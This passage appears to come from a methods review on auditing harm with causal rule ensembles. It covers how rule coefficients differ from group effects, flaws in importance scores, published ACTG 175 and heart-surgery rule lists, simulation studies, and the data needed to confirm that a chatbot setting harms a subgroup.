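The stricter mode harms 10% of users. Rule C also covers 10% of users, but the two groups are not the same, and most heavy users gain one point. Exempting all heavy users raises the average gain from 3.7 to 3.78, while exempting only the users in the three harmed rows raises it to 4.08. The hardest-hit users, who lose 5 points, make up a tenth of heavy users, and no rule in the list covers only them. No users meet B and C without writing in English, but any who did would have lost 9 points.

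A model with 25 rules allows about 33.5 million combinations of met and unmet rules, too many to list. The auditor can instead compute the estimated effect for each user, select the users whose estimates are below zero, and see which rules each of them meets. Those combinations are the candidates to check on held-out users.

The signs in a list also depend on how the model expresses a pattern. The three-rule model could instead have a constant of +6 for everyone and a coefficient of −6 for "does not write in English". Every user's estimate would stay the same, but the list would have three negative rules, including one for a badly harmed group that was not listed before. Every tree split produces both versions of the rule, and the penalty may keep either. In the Causal Rule Ensemble, which measures coefficients relative to the average effect, a rule with a negative coefficient can likewise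 describe a group that gains.

In real data, a rule's coefficient can be very different from the group effect. *A New Causal Rule Learning Approach to Interpretable Estimation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of closing a hole between the upper chambers of the heart, one with a catheter and one through a small incision in the chest, in about 2,800 patients who were not randomly assigned. The outcome was days spent out of hospital in the year after discharge, and a positive effect favours the catheter. The method estimates a group effect for each rule, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the products for all the rules a patient meets.

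Wu and colleagues list the eight rules with the largest products. All eight group effects are positive, between 2.92 and 7.79 days, but five of the eight weights are negative. For children over five and up to nine years old, the group effect is a gain of 7.62 days, while the rule's contribution to each child's estimate is −323 days. Because the outcome cannot exceed 365 days, a contribution that large makes sense only in combination with other rules that offset it. For example, one rule for patients over eight with the mildest grade of heart failure adds 303 days, and an overlapping rule for patients over seven with the same grade and one further condition subtracts 302. Together, the two rules add less than one day to the estimate for a patient who meets both.

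Wu and colleagues estimate that the catheter procedure gives the children more days out of hospital, so the children's −323 is not a loss. They nevertheless treat it as one, and suggest that the children may spend more days in hospital because fewer of them had the procedure (81%, against 85% of other patients).

### Importance scores

A model may keep dozens of rules, and analysts usually decide which to read by sorting them by importance. Friedman and Popescu introduced the score with RuleFit. Wan and colleagues and Hiraishi and colleagues adapted it to effects:

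Iₖ = |δₖ| √(ρₖ(1 − ρₖ)),

where ρₖ is the rule's support. The square root is the rule's standard deviation, so the score measures how much the rule makes the estimated effects vary from user to user. That is a sensible way to find the rules that matter most to the model, but it is a poor way to find harm.

The score drops the sign of the coefficient and gives little weight to small groups. A rule true of 1% of users needs about five times the coefficient of a rule true of half of them to get the same score. In the example, rule B scores 1.83, rule A scores 1.80 and rule C scores 1.50. Rule C is the only rule in the list that marks a reversal, and an auditor who read just the top two would miss it.

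The score also doesn't take other rules into account. In the heart data, the rules that contribute +303 and −302 days each look very influential, but they almost cancel for patients who meet both. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, warn that RuleFit's measures may be inaccurate when effects compensate for each other in this way. Near-duplicate rules, by contrast, get scores that are too low. If the model splits a harm of −8 between two nearly identical rules with coefficients of −4, each gets about half the score a single rule would have had, and both may fall below the cutoff.

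An auditor looking for harm could instead rank the rules by total loss, which is each group's size multiplied by its effect, and could also include the users for whom each rule is false. Averaged over all users, the loss is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 points among heavy users and 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.29 points among people who do not write in English, so this ranking puts the people who do not write in English first.

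### A published list, line by line

Three papers have applied rule ensembles to the same drug trial, AIDS Clinical Trials Group Study 175 (ACTG 175). The trial randomly assigned 2,139 adults with HIV to one of four treatments. It was designed for people with 200 to 500 CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys) per cubic millimetre of blood. Random assignment makes the trial a fair place to see what these methods find when confounding is not a concern.

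Hiraishi and colleagues compared 522 patients who took zidovudine plus a second drug with 532 who took zidovudine alone. Their paper calls the second drug zalcitabine in one place and didanosine in another. It was probably didanosine, since *Heterogeneous Mediation Analysis for Cox Proportional Hazards Model With Multiple Mediators* gives the same group sizes and names that drug. The outcome was the change in a patient's CD4 count after about 20 weeks, so a positive effect is a benefit. The model could use 15 characteristics and kept 25 effect rules. The paper prints eight of them.

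| Rule | Coefficient | Support | Printed importance | Importance by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weight under 102.4 kg, CD4 under 147 | +71.44 | 0.01 | 100 | 82 |
| 2. Male, weight under 55.1 kg, CD4 at least 230.5 | +61.21 | 0.01 | 86 | 70 |
| 3. Non-white, age at least 38.5, at least 771.5 days of earlier HIV treatment | +54.51 | 0.02 | 76 | 88 |
| 4. Weight 62.94 to 67.54 kg, under 382.5 days of earlier treatment | +31.67 | 0.06 | 44 | 87 |
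| 5. Has injected drugs, CD4 under 302 | +30.41 | 0.05 | 43 | 77 |
| 6. Age at least 39, CD4 at least 447.5, CD8 at least 685 | +29.67 | 0.05 | 42 | 75 |
| 7. Age at least 41.5, weight at least 63.5 kg, CD4 at least 433.5 | +28.72 | 0.04 | 40 | 65 |
| 8. Age at least 24.5, CD4 under 5226.5 | +24.20 | 0.85 | 34 | 100 |

The last column shows the scores given by the paper's importance formula, using the printed coefficients and rounded supports and setting the top score to 100. These differ from the printed scores, which are just the coefficients rescaled, and they move rule 8 from last place to first. The difference matters because Hiraishi and colleagues used the printed scores to choose the eight rules.

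Unlike the other rules, Rule 8 mostly reflects the drug combination working better on average, rather than an effect specific to people over 24. As printed, its CD4 condition excludes nobody, since 5226.5 is more than ten times the trial's intended upper limit. Trees place cutoffs between values that occur in the data, so the figure is probably a misprint. The remaining condition, "age at least 24.5", is true of 85% of patients. The model has no separate term for an effect that everyone shares, and this rule captures most of that effect.

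The other coefficients are additions to that baseline. Anyone who meets rule 3, 6 or 7 is also old enough to meet rule 8. For patients who meet rule 3, the two rules together contribute 54.51 + 24.20 = 78.71 cells. A white man of 45 who weighs 70 kg and has a CD4 count of 460 and a CD8 count of 900 meets rules 6, 7 and 8, which together contribute 82.59 cells. This total is larger than any single coefficient in the table, although none of the three rules has a coefficient among the largest.

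The largest coefficients are based on very few patients. A support of 0.01 is about 10 of the 1,054 patients, and 0.02 is about 20. If 10 patients are split evenly between the arms, and changes in CD4 count have a standard deviation of 100 cells, the difference between the arms' means has a standard error of 63 cells. A coefficient of 71 could easily come from one or two unusual patients. Rule 1 is also odd because it describes patients with CD4 counts under 147, although the trial was intended for people with counts above 200.

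Besides the coefficients, Hiraishi and colleagues reported the group effect for each of the eight rules, which is the right number to report. They calculated it by comparing the two arms' mean outcomes among the patients who met the rule. All eight 95% confidence intervals lay above zero, and three lay above the trial's overall average effect. But the intervals don't account for the fact that the model selected its rules using the same patients' data. A rule for 10 patients gets a large coefficient partly because the treated ones happened to do well, and averaging the same 10 patients again counts that luck twice.

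They also ranked the patients by estimated effect and divided them into thirds. The difference between the arms was largest in the top third, as it should be if the estimates are good. But a model that had fitted only noise would tend to pass this test too, because its estimates would be high for whichever kinds of patients had done well by chance. The test is informative only with patients who were not used to fit the model.

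For an auditor, the main result is that all eight printed coefficients are positive. Hiraishi and colleagues report that most of the 25 coefficients lay between 0 and 15. The list therefore contains no evidence of a reversal, but it does not rule one out. The obvious place to look for one is among the 15% of patients outside rule 8, who miss the baseline gain of 24 cells and whom no printed rule describes as a group.

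### Three lists from one trial

Wan and colleagues had analysed the trial a year earlier and reported a group that did better on zidovudine alone. They first removed everyone whose starting CD4 count was outside 200 to 500, so a rule such as "CD4 under 147" could not appear. Their outcome was the change in CD4 count as a fraction of the starting count. In their later paper on survival outcomes, they used the same two arms but measured the time until a patient died, developed AIDS or had a marked fall in CD4 count.

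| | Hiraishi and colleagues | Wan and colleagues (2022) | Wan and colleagues (survival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on two drugs / on zidovudine alone | 522 / 532 | 436 / 419 | 436 / 419 |
| Outcome | Change in CD4 count | Change as a fraction of the starting count | Time until an event |
| Characteristics available | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Rules kept / printed | 25 / 8 | 98 / 6 | 16 / 16 |
| Printed rules that point towards harm | 0 | 1 | 0 |

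The six rules printed in 2022 are those with above-average importance and a support over 0.1. That filter excludes rules based on a handful of patients, but it also hides any harmed group smaller than about 85 people. Five of the six coefficients are positive, from +0.03 to +0.06. The sixth is −0.07, for patients under 33.5 years old with a CD4 count below 341.5 and a CD8 count between 551 and 1184. Wan and colleagues concluded that these patients benefit from zidovudine alone.

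The negative coefficient does not support that conclusion, because many of these patients also meet rules with positive coefficients. For example, a 30-year-old who weighs 75 kg and has a CD4 count of 300 and a CD8 count of 600 gets −0.07 from the negative rule, +0.06 from a rule for patients under 34.5 with CD4 counts between 289.5 and 392, and +0.04 from a rule for patients over 70 kg. The total is +0.03, in favour of the combination, before counting the 92 unprinted rules and the linear terms. About 100 patients meet the negative rule. Comparing the mean outcomes of those on two drugs and those on one would show which treatment did better in this group, but the result would still need to be confirmed in new patients.

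The survival list doesn't support a reversal either. Its numbers are hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in the two arms. They are scored the other way, so a ratio below 1 means the combination helped. The 16 printed ratios run from 0.21 to 1.00. A 30-year-old with a CD4 count of 250 and a CD8 count of 800 meets the negative rule of 2022. In the survival model, the same patient meets two rules that favour the combination, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.75. Ratios multiply, so by these two rules the patient's event rate on the combination is about 53% of the rate on zidovudine alone.

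Both findings could be true, since a drug might do little for a patient's CD4 count in the first months and still delay illness. But the simpler explanation is that the 2022 rule does not show a reversal. It has a negative coefficient but no reported group effect, and neither of the other lists contains a group that the combination seems to harm.

The two rules with ratios of 0.71 and 0.75 are also near duplicates that describe almost the same patients. One requires a CD4 count below 266.5 and an age below 39.5, and the other a CD4 count below 268 and an age below 39. Wan and colleagues noticed this and concluded that the estimated benefit for those patients is much greater than for patients who meet the other rules. They also plotted survival in both arms within each main group, which shows the group effect directly, although again for the patients whose data were used to build the rules.

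The lists partly overlap. Both the survival model and the model of Hiraishi and colleagues have rules for extra benefit among patients over about 40 with higher CD4 counts. White patients who reported no homosexual activity are the top printed group in the 2022 list and appear again in the survival list, with an upper limit on CD4 count. Wan and colleagues note that Spanbauer and Sparapani reported a similar result in 2021. A pattern that recurs with a different outcome and model deserves more attention than one that appears once. But it is not independent confirmation, because the analyses use mostly the same patients, and any chance imbalance between the arms would reappear in all of them.

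### How stable a list is

The three ACTG 175 papers used different outcomes, patients and methods, so comparing them cannot show how much a list of rules would change by chance alone. To measure that, an analyst has to repeat one analysis on many random resamples of the same users. The stability selection of Lee and colleagues repeats only the choice of rules, not the estimates behind them.

Wu and colleagues repeated their analysis on 100 resamples of the heart data, producing 100 rule sets. The eight rules they discuss come from one set picked at random, so another draw could have produced a different list. Those eight rules use age cutoffs of 5, 7, 8, 9 and 15. Wu and colleagues suggest that this variety may reflect interactions, though they acknowledge that there is little evidence for them. Noise would also produce cutoffs that differ by a year or two.

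Wu and colleagues compare their list with those of two other methods, including the Causal Rule Ensemble. That method's best groups from all 100 resamples had nearly identical cutoffs. They consider this similarity a weakness because it gives doctors less insight. An auditor should usually prefer it, since a group that appears in many resamples is more likely to be real. However, the comparison is imperfect because some of the characteristics, such as the grade of heart failure, take only a few whole-number values, which left the cutoffs little room to vary.

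Part of the instability is harmless. When two rules describe nearly the same users, the lasso may keep either, and a few changed records can swap one for the other. If half the resamples return "account under 30 days old" and the other half return "account under 33 days old", an auditor who counts exact matches would call the result unstable. A better check compares the users the rules describe, for example by dividing the number of users in both groups by the number in either. Wu and colleagues use this measure in their simulations to compare the people a treatment truly helps with those it is estimated to help. If 11% of accounts are under 33 days old and 10% are under 30, the overlap is 91%, and the two rules are the same finding for practical purposes.

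Swaps between unrelated groups are more serious, and ordinary confidence intervals do not reflect them. Spadaccini and colleagues explain that the uncertainty reported for a coefficient is calculated as if the set of rules were fixed, but the rules also depend on the data. In a random forest, each tree is trained on about 63% of the observations. Its rules already fit those observations well, and the regression then measures how well the rules fit the same observations. In one of their examples, this made an irrelevant characteristic appear to have a significant effect at some of its values.

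Their remedy is to generate the rules from artificial outcomes. They first fit a random forest and predict each person's outcome using only trees trained without that person's data. They then add random noise to the predictions and grow new trees on the results, drawing fresh noise for each tree. They use the real outcomes again only when the regression estimates the coefficients. This makes it less likely that a quirk in one person's record will both produce a rule and appear to confirm it. An auditor cannot use the method as it stands, because it predicts outcomes rather than estimating the effect of a measure. The same idea could be adapted to effect rules, but honest splitting is simpler when there are enough users.

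Spadaccini and colleagues also change which rules the model can choose from. Ordinary RuleFit takes three rules from a path with three conditions, and all three include the first condition. Their version offers all seven combinations of the conditions and discourages the longer ones. Suppose a measure harms everyone who is active at night, but the trees always split on account age first. Ordinary RuleFit would need two rules to express the harm, "new account used at night" and "old account used at night". If the penalty dropped one of them, the auditor would wrongly conclude that account age mattered. When "active at night" is available by itself, the model can represent the harm with that one rule.

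### Whether people read the rules correctly

The case for rules depends on people being able to understand them, and the published examples give reason to worry that people misread them. Wan and colleagues took a negative coefficient as proof that a group does better without the second drug. Wu and colleagues looked for the cause of a loss in a group for which they had estimated a gain. Both teams had designed their methods and knew that the coefficients must be added together. An engineer or a policy team with a list of 25 rules is unlikely to do better without help. Two misreadings are too few to estimate an error rate, however, and rules are interpreted correctly elsewhere in the same literature, as in the survival paper's explanation of its duplicated rules.

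To interpret a rule such as "Active at night, −4" correctly, the reader needs to know which other rules night users meet. The usual columns of coefficient, support and importance don't include that information. The rule's simple wording may add to the problem, because it looks like a complete statement about night users.

An operator can test whether its staff read the lists correctly, because the right answers can be calculated from the model. With the three rules from the example, it could ask them whether the stricter mode harms night users on average, and how the mode affects a heavy user who writes in English and is active only by day. Under the model, the mode helps night users by 0.3 points on average and the heavy user by 1 point. Someone who answers that it harms night users by 4 points has mistaken the coefficient for the group effect.

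Better tables would prevent much of this. The auditor can list each rule with the number of users in each arm, the group effect estimated on held-out users with its confidence interval, and the same effect for everyone outside the rule. Coefficients can go in an appendix for people who want to rebuild the model. Readers would then see +0.3 for night users and −2.9 for people who do not write in English, without having to add anything up.

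## Simulations in which the true effects are known

Nobody can check whether the rules from a trial such as ACTG 175 are right, because nobody knows the drugs' true effect on any group of patients. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true effects. A computer generates imaginary subjects, calculates each one's outcome from a formula that includes the treatment's effect, and adds random noise. The researcher then gives an analysis method the data that a real analyst would have, and compares its estimates with the effects in the formula.

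An auditor wants to know how often a method finds a harmed group that exists, and how often it reports one that doesn't, but the published simulations of rule ensembles mostly measure the average accuracy of the estimated effects. Several of these simulations contain harmed groups, including some in which the researchers did not count how often the method found those groups.

### Accuracy of the estimated effects

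Wan and colleagues generated datasets of 600 subjects with 50, 100, 200 or 400 characteristics each, half of them continuous and half yes-or-no. Only the first five characteristics affected anything. A subject's outcome was

y = μ(x) + (z − ½) τ(x) + ε,

where z is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, τ(x) is the treatment's effect, μ(x) is what the two arms have in common, and ε is noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Three formulas for μ and four for τ made twelve scenarios. The effect was 2 for everyone, or it followed a straight line, a curve or a set of steps. The stepped effect was

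τ(x) = 2 × (number of the first five characteristics above zero) − 5,

so it ran from −5 to +5 in jumps of 2.

Wan and colleagues ran each scenario both with and without random assignment. In the non-random version, the probability of treatment rose with μ − τ/2, a subject's expected outcome without treatment. If μ is zero, a subject whom the treatment harms by 5 points has a 92% chance of getting it, and one whom it helps by 5 points has an 8% chance. A raw comparison of the arms would therefore be badly misleading. However, none of the scenarios had a hidden confounder. Assignment depended only on characteristics in the data, so the analysts could estimate the propensity score and use it to correct the comparison.

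The score was the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the estimated and true effects in a new set of subjects. The four rival methods all give estimates that are hard to interpret. Causal forest and PTO forest average many trees, BART adds up many small ones, and causal MARS joins straight segments, so it can fit slopes and bends.

Hiraishi and colleagues used the same outcome formula, noise and competing methods, but only random assignment. They varied the number of subjects (600 or 1,000), the number of characteristics (100, 200 or 400), the formula for μ (four versions) and the formula for τ (four versions), for a total of 96 settings.

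| Shape of the true effect | Result for Wan and colleagues' method | Result for Hiraishi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Lowest error; BART close when there were few characteristics | Lowest error in some settings, level with or behind PTO forest in others |
| Straight line | Level with causal MARS, or slightly behind | Not tested |
| Squares and products | Behind causal MARS | Usually second to causal MARS |
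| Sine and exponential | Not tested | Slightly behind causal MARS and PTO forest |
| Same for everyone | About level with the rivals (true effect 2) | Estimates of zero (true effect 0) |

Rule ensembles did best when the true effect was itself made of rules, which an auditor can't know in advance. A single rule can describe harm confined to people who write in one language, but rules can only approximate harm that grows with every hour of use. In most of these tests, the loss of accuracy was modest when the true effect wasn't made of rules. Wan and colleagues' method also lost accuracy when μ was a complicated curve, whatever the shape of the effect.

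Both methods coped well with irrelevant data. Their errors stayed roughly level as the number of characteristics rose to 400, while BART's errors grew, as did causal forest's in Hiraishi and colleagues' tests. This is useful to an operator who records hundreds of facts about each account. The ranking of the methods was much the same with and without random assignment. *Causal Rule Ensemble Approach for Multi-Arm Data* (Wan, Tanioka and Shimokawa, 2025) presents a later version for several treatments, which had lower bias and higher accuracy than rival methods in the paper's own simulations.

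The settings with no effect provide some evidence about false alarms. Hiraishi and colleagues' method and BART estimated zero effect, and causal forest came close. Causal MARS and PTO forest estimated effects that did not exist under two of the four formulas for μ. This favours the rule ensemble, but it is an easy case. The T-learner's false reversal in the earlier example arose when a measure helped everyone equally and one arm was very small, whereas Hiraishi and colleagues always used arms of about equal size. Wan and colleagues did simulate an equal gain for everyone, but they reported squared error, which doesn't show whether the method estimated a loss for any group.

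Hiraishi and colleagues' stepped scenario contains a genuine reversal. The effect is

τ(x) = 2 + 0.3 [x₄ > −3] − 4 [x₅ > 0] + 0.7 [x₇ < 1],

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if not. The first condition is true of almost everyone and the last of 84% of subjects. The average effect therefore works out at a gain of 0.89, but the half of subjects with x₅ above zero lose 1.11 on average. A single short rule, "x₅ above zero", describes all of them. Hiraishi and colleagues could have counted how often their method produced that rule with a negative group effect, but they did not report such a count.

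They did report how well each method ranked subjects from smallest to largest effect. With 600 subjects, their method ranked them best under three of the four formulas for μ in the stepped scenario, with one exception when there were 100 characteristics. A good ranking puts the harmed subjects at the bottom, which helps an auditor decide where to look. But it doesn't show where gains turn into losses, because adding 2 points to every estimate would leave the ranking unchanged and make the losses look like gains.

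Squared error can be even less informative, because a model that misses the harmed group can score better than one that finds it. In the running example, suppose one model estimates a gain of 3 points for every user of the stricter mode. It is off by 1 point for the 90% of users who gain 4 and by 9 points for the 10% who lose 6, so its mean squared error is 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9. A second model finds the harmed group, estimating a loss of 2 for them and a gain of 8 for the majority. It is off by 4 points for everyone, so its mean squared error is 16.

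### Recovering the true rules

Lee and colleagues came closer to the auditor's question by checking whether their Causal Rule Ensemble returned the rules they had planted. Each dataset had 2,000 subjects with ten yes-or-no characteristics. The treatment lowered the outcome by k for subjects with the first characteristic but not the second, and raised it by k for subjects with the fifth but not the sixth. About 19% of subjects lost k, another 19% gained k, and the rest were unaffected because neither rule applied or both did and cancelled out. The average effect was zero, so neither group's effect had the opposite sign to the average, but a method that finds both rules still separates a harmed group from a helped one.

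Treatment was not assigned at random. The characteristics that marked the harmed group also made treatment more likely. Members of that group had a 50% or 73% chance of being treated, depending on a third characteristic, compared with 12% to 50% for everyone else. All of these characteristics were in the data.

Lee and colleagues tried six estimators in the first step and ran each version 250 times for each value of k. They measured recall, the share of true rules that the method found, and precision, the share of reported rules that were true. Every version found both true rules by the time k reached 3. The versions built on an S-learner and on Bayesian causal forest also reported irrelevant rules, even when k was above 3. Lee and colleagues suggest a stricter cutoff in stability selection to remove them. The T-learner version was more precise, perhaps because about 40% of subjects were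 treated, so neither arm was small. When the effects were weak, a version built on BART did best.

An effect of 3 is very large, because the noise had a standard deviation of 1. If wellbeing scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across users, an equally large effect would be a loss of 60 points. The recall figures combine the two rules, so they don't show whether the harmed group was harder to find than the helped one.

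Lee and colleagues used the same simulated data to measure how much the rules improved the estimates. The figures below are root mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Estimator | Used alone | Used within the Causal Rule Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented inverse probability weighting | 2.08 | 0.13 |
| T-learner | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| S-learner | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.13 | 0.15 |

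The first row shows the benefit of averaging. Augmented inverse probability weighting gives very noisy values for individuals, but much of the noise cancels out over the hundreds of subjects who meet a rule. Bayesian causal forest already smooths its estimates, so averaging brought no further benefit. The conditions were favourable, since the true effect consisted of exactly two short rules.

An earlier version of the paper compared the method with a single causal tree, which splits subjects wherever the difference between the arms changes most. The ensemble reported 4 to 7 rules and the tree 10 to 84. A shorter list is easier to check, but it may still omit the harmed group. The estimates were most accurate when a quarter of the data was used to find rules and the rest to estimate their effects. An auditor who worries more about missing a group may want to use a larger share to find rules.

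The earlier version also has a test with smaller effects. The test used a simplified method that estimates individual effects with Bayesian causal forest and then describes them with one tree instead of an ensemble. Subjects with neither of two characteristics gained a fixed amount, those with both (a quarter of all subjects) lost the same amount, and those with only one were unaffected. Lee and colleagues generated 500 datasets for each combination of size and design. They do not define the figures in their table, but these appear to be the share of datasets in which the method recovered the true groups.

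| Gain or loss | Assignment | 500 subjects | 1,000 subjects | 5,000 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Random | 27% | 39% | 100% |
| 0.5 | Depends on recorded characteristics | 3% | 20% | 99% |
| 1 | Random | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | Depends on recorded characteristics | 84% | 99% | 100% |

With 1,000 subjects and non-random assignment, halving the effect from 1 to 0.5 cut the recovery rate from 99% to 20%. The noise again had a standard deviation of 1, so even the smaller effect was half a standard deviation. An auditor who ran this method on 1,000 users and found no harmed group would have learned very little. A single causal tree did far worse under the same conditions. With an effect of 0.5, it recovered the groups in 2%, 3% and 5% of datasets as the number of subjects rose, and with an effect of 1, it recovered them in at most 14%.

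The pattern in this test was also easy for a tree to detect. Each of the two characteristics lowers the effect by the same amount, so a tree can detect either one on its own. Harm to people with exactly one of the two characteristics, as in the classifier that Kearns and colleagues imagined, could be undetectable when each characteristic is considered separately. Neither of the tests by Lee and colleagues includes such a group.

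### Rival ways to search for groups

Wu and colleagues tested Causal Rule Learning, the method behind the heart-surgery rules, in 54 settings with 100 repetitions each. The method takes its rules from a causal forest and uses a lasso to set most of their weights to zero. Each dataset had 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 subjects, with treatment assigned at random. They fitted the method on 70% of the subjects and tested it on the other 30%. The treatment helped one, three or five groups by amounts from k to 3k, where k ranged from 5 to 30.

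Every setting also had a group that lost k. With three helped groups, the harmed group was one eighth of all subjects and the average effect was a gain of 0.625k, so this is one of the few simulated cases that resemble the auditor's problem. But Wu and colleagues measured only how well the methods recovered the subjects who benefit, because most of the rival methods search for those subjects.

One of their other scores does depend on finding the harmed group. It is the average outcome if subjects get the treatment only when their estimated effect is positive. With three helped groups, treating everyone yields an average gain of 0.625k, and sparing the harmed eighth raises that to 0.75k. Causal Rule Learning, causal forest and a single causal tree did equally well on this score because, Wu and colleagues explain, their estimates had the same signs. The signs probably matched because losses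 of 5 to 30 points are easy to detect when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the harmed group has hundreds of members. When harm is this easy to detect, the score is little help to an auditor choosing between the methods.

Causal Rule Learning was more accurate overall, especially with large effects, many groups and many subjects. Wu and colleagues also compared its errors with those of the Causal Rule Ensemble within the groups that the Causal Rule Ensemble had found. Causal Rule Learning had much lower errors. They report that the Causal Rule Ensemble usually found only one group, but in Lee and colleagues' simulations it reliably found both planted rules. The two sets of simulations used different settings and may have tuned the method differently. Wu and colleagues also describe the Causal Rule Ensemble as a search for groups with enhanced effects, although its coefficients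 can be positive or negative.

This disagreement is hard to resolve from the published results because every team tested its own method and so had an interest in the outcome. Wan and colleagues, Hiraishi and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues also left each other's methods out of their main comparisons. Wu and colleagues tested someone else's rule ensemble, but they had designed a competing method. An auditor should give more weight to results that are unfavorable to the team reporting them, such as the wins for causal MARS on curved effects and the 3% recovery rate.

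Chiu's algorithm condenses existing effect estimates into short rules and joins them with "or" to describe a group. It maximises the group's share of all subjects, raised to a power α, times a rescaled measure of the group's effect. At α = 0, group size does not matter, and higher values favour larger groups. The search adds, removes and replaces rules or single conditions. Early on, it often accepts changes that make the result worse, to avoid settling too soon on a mediocre answer. Running it at several values of α gives groups ranging from small ones with large effects to large ones with smaller effects.

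In the first of Chiu's two simulations, 1,000 subjects had ten yes-or-no characteristics, and three overlapping rules determined the effects. The algorithm found every group for which no alternative was better in both size and effect when the rules' effects were 4.5, 6.5 and 7, but only some of these groups when the effects were 1, 5 and 10. In the second simulation, 10,000 subjects had ten continuous characteristics, and the effect rose smoothly with six of them. Of the 69 combinations of characteristics in the resulting rules, 58 were real interactions, and 161 of the 170 conditions had the right direction. The smallest groups looked better in the data used to find them than in held-out data.

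The search appears to have started from the true effects in both simulations, so these results show how well the algorithm summarises good estimates, not how well it works with noisy ones. Neither simulation included subjects whom the treatment harmed. To look for harm, an auditor could multiply every estimate by −1 before the search, so that large losses count as large effects, but Chiu does not test this. The formula divides by the largest effect, so the flipped version makes sense only if at least one user's original estimate is negative.

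Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subgroups with Maximum Treatment Effects Without Causal Heuristics*, question whether a search for groups needs special causal methods. They assume that the population divides into pieces, and that everyone in a piece has the same expected outcome in a given arm. They prove that the group with the largest effect is then one of those pieces, because the effect on any group is a weighted average of the effects on the pieces it contains, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. An analyst can therefore find the pieces with an ordinary method for predicting outcomes, estimate the effect in each, and pick the piece with the largest effect. Yang and colleagues use a single decision tree. In their tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, it identified the best group more accurately than a wide range of other methods.

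The proof also works in the other direction, since an average cannot be lower than its lowest part. The most harmed group is therefore also one of the pieces, and an auditor can find it by picking the piece with the lowest effect instead of the highest. The theorem assumes that the analyst has found the right pieces and that there are no hidden confounders, though a supplement to the extended version covers the case where there are. With limited data, a tree that predicts outcomes may never isolate the harmed group, for the same reason that an S-learner can miss one.

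Yang and colleagues also object to methods that estimate individual effects and then describe them with rules. They argue that individual effects are harder to estimate than group effects, and that errors in them can produce the wrong groups. This criticism applies to the Causal Rule Ensemble and to Chiu's algorithm. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is manageable when groups are large and effects are strong, because their method found both rules even when it started from the very noisy estimates produced by augmented inverse probability weighting.

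Causal Rule Learning and the three main rule ensembles need no change of sign, because they estimate both gains and losses, and an auditor can select the users with negative estimates. The other two searches, once flipped, will return a "worst" group even if the measure helps everyone and that group only gains the least. The auditor therefore has to check on held-out users that the group's effect is below zero.

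### How the planted harm compares with an audit

The simulated harm was mostly much easier to find than the harm in the running example, where a tenth of users lose 6 points and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20. The table is calculated from the studies' formulas and shows each loss divided by the standard deviation of the noise or, for the stricter mode, of the scores.

| Simulation | Average effect | Share of subjects harmed | Loss in standard deviations |
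|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, stepped effect | 0 | 50% | 2 to 10 |
| Hiraishi and colleagues, stepped effect | +0.89 | 50% | 2 to 3.4 |
| Lee and colleagues, two planted rules | 0 | 19% | Varied, to above 3 |
| Lee and colleagues, single tree | 0 | 25% | 0.5 or 1 |
| Wu and colleagues, three helped groups | +0.625k | 12.5% | 5 to 30 |
| Stricter mode (running example) | +3 | 10% | 0.3 |

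In the two simulations with a positive average effect, the losses are at least six times as large, in these units, as the stricter mode's. In the test with the smallest losses, the harmed group is two and a half times the size of the stricter mode's, and the simplified method needed more than 1,000 subjects to be reliable. Good scores in these papers are therefore weak evidence that a rule ensemble would find the group harmed by the stricter mode, although it might still do so with enough users.

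Most of these simulations also drew each characteristic independently of the others. Real characteristics are correlated. For example, people who use a chatbot at night may also be younger and send more messages. When two characteristics are correlated, a lasso can keep the wrong one, and a simulation with independent characteristics will rarely show how often this happens.

An operator can run a more relevant test by adding invented effects to its own records, which keeps the real noise and overlaps between characteristics. It could randomly divide users who never had the stricter mode into two imaginary arms. In one arm, it would subtract 6 points from the scores of new accounts used at night and add 4 to everyone else's. It would then run the whole analysis, including the held-out check, and see whether it found a negative effect for that group. Repeating this a few hundred times with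 new random arms would give a detection rate for harm of that size. Adding 3 points to everyone in that arm instead would give the rate of false alarms.

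## How much data it takes to establish a reversal

When a rule has a negative estimated effect in an operator's real data, the measure may be harming the users who meet the rule, or the two arms may differ by chance. How easily the operator can tell which depends on how many users meet the rule, how large the harm is, and how many other rules the analyst examined.

### Why the worst-looking group looks too bad

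An estimated group effect is the true effect plus an error. If n users in each arm meet a rule, and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the typical size of the error (the standard error) is σ√(2/n). An analyst who picks the lowest of many estimates will usually pick one with a negative error. With 25 independent estimates and no real differences between the groups, the lowest is on average about 2 standard errors too low, and with 100 it is about 2.5.

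Small groups make a false reversal more likely. Suppose the stricter mode raises every user's score by 3 points and scores have a standard deviation of 20. The lowest of 25 group estimates will typically be about −2.6 with 100 users per arm in each group, and about +1.2 with 1,000.

Selection also exaggerates real harm. Suppose a group truly loses 2 points and has 200 users in each arm. The standard error is 2 points, so the loss is significant in a conventional test at the 5% level only if the estimate is below −3.9. Any significant estimate is therefore at least about twice the true loss.

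Honest splitting removes this bias because the errors in the held-out estimates did not influence the choice of rules. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) proposed it for decision trees, along with a way of growing the trees that takes the held-out estimation into account. The method rewards splits that separate different effects and penalises splits that leave groups too small to estimate well (*The State of Applied Econometrics*, 2016). With honest splitting, the confidence intervals remain accurate even if the search covered many characteristics.

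Using separate users for the search and the final estimates leaves less data for each. If each step gets half the users, the final estimates have standard errors 41% larger than they would with all the users. For the search, *Using Recursive Partitioning to Find and Estimate Heterogenous Treatment Effects* (2018) points out that trees grown on fewer people may have fewer leaves, which can bias the results. In an audit, a small harmed group may therefore stay hidden inside a larger one.

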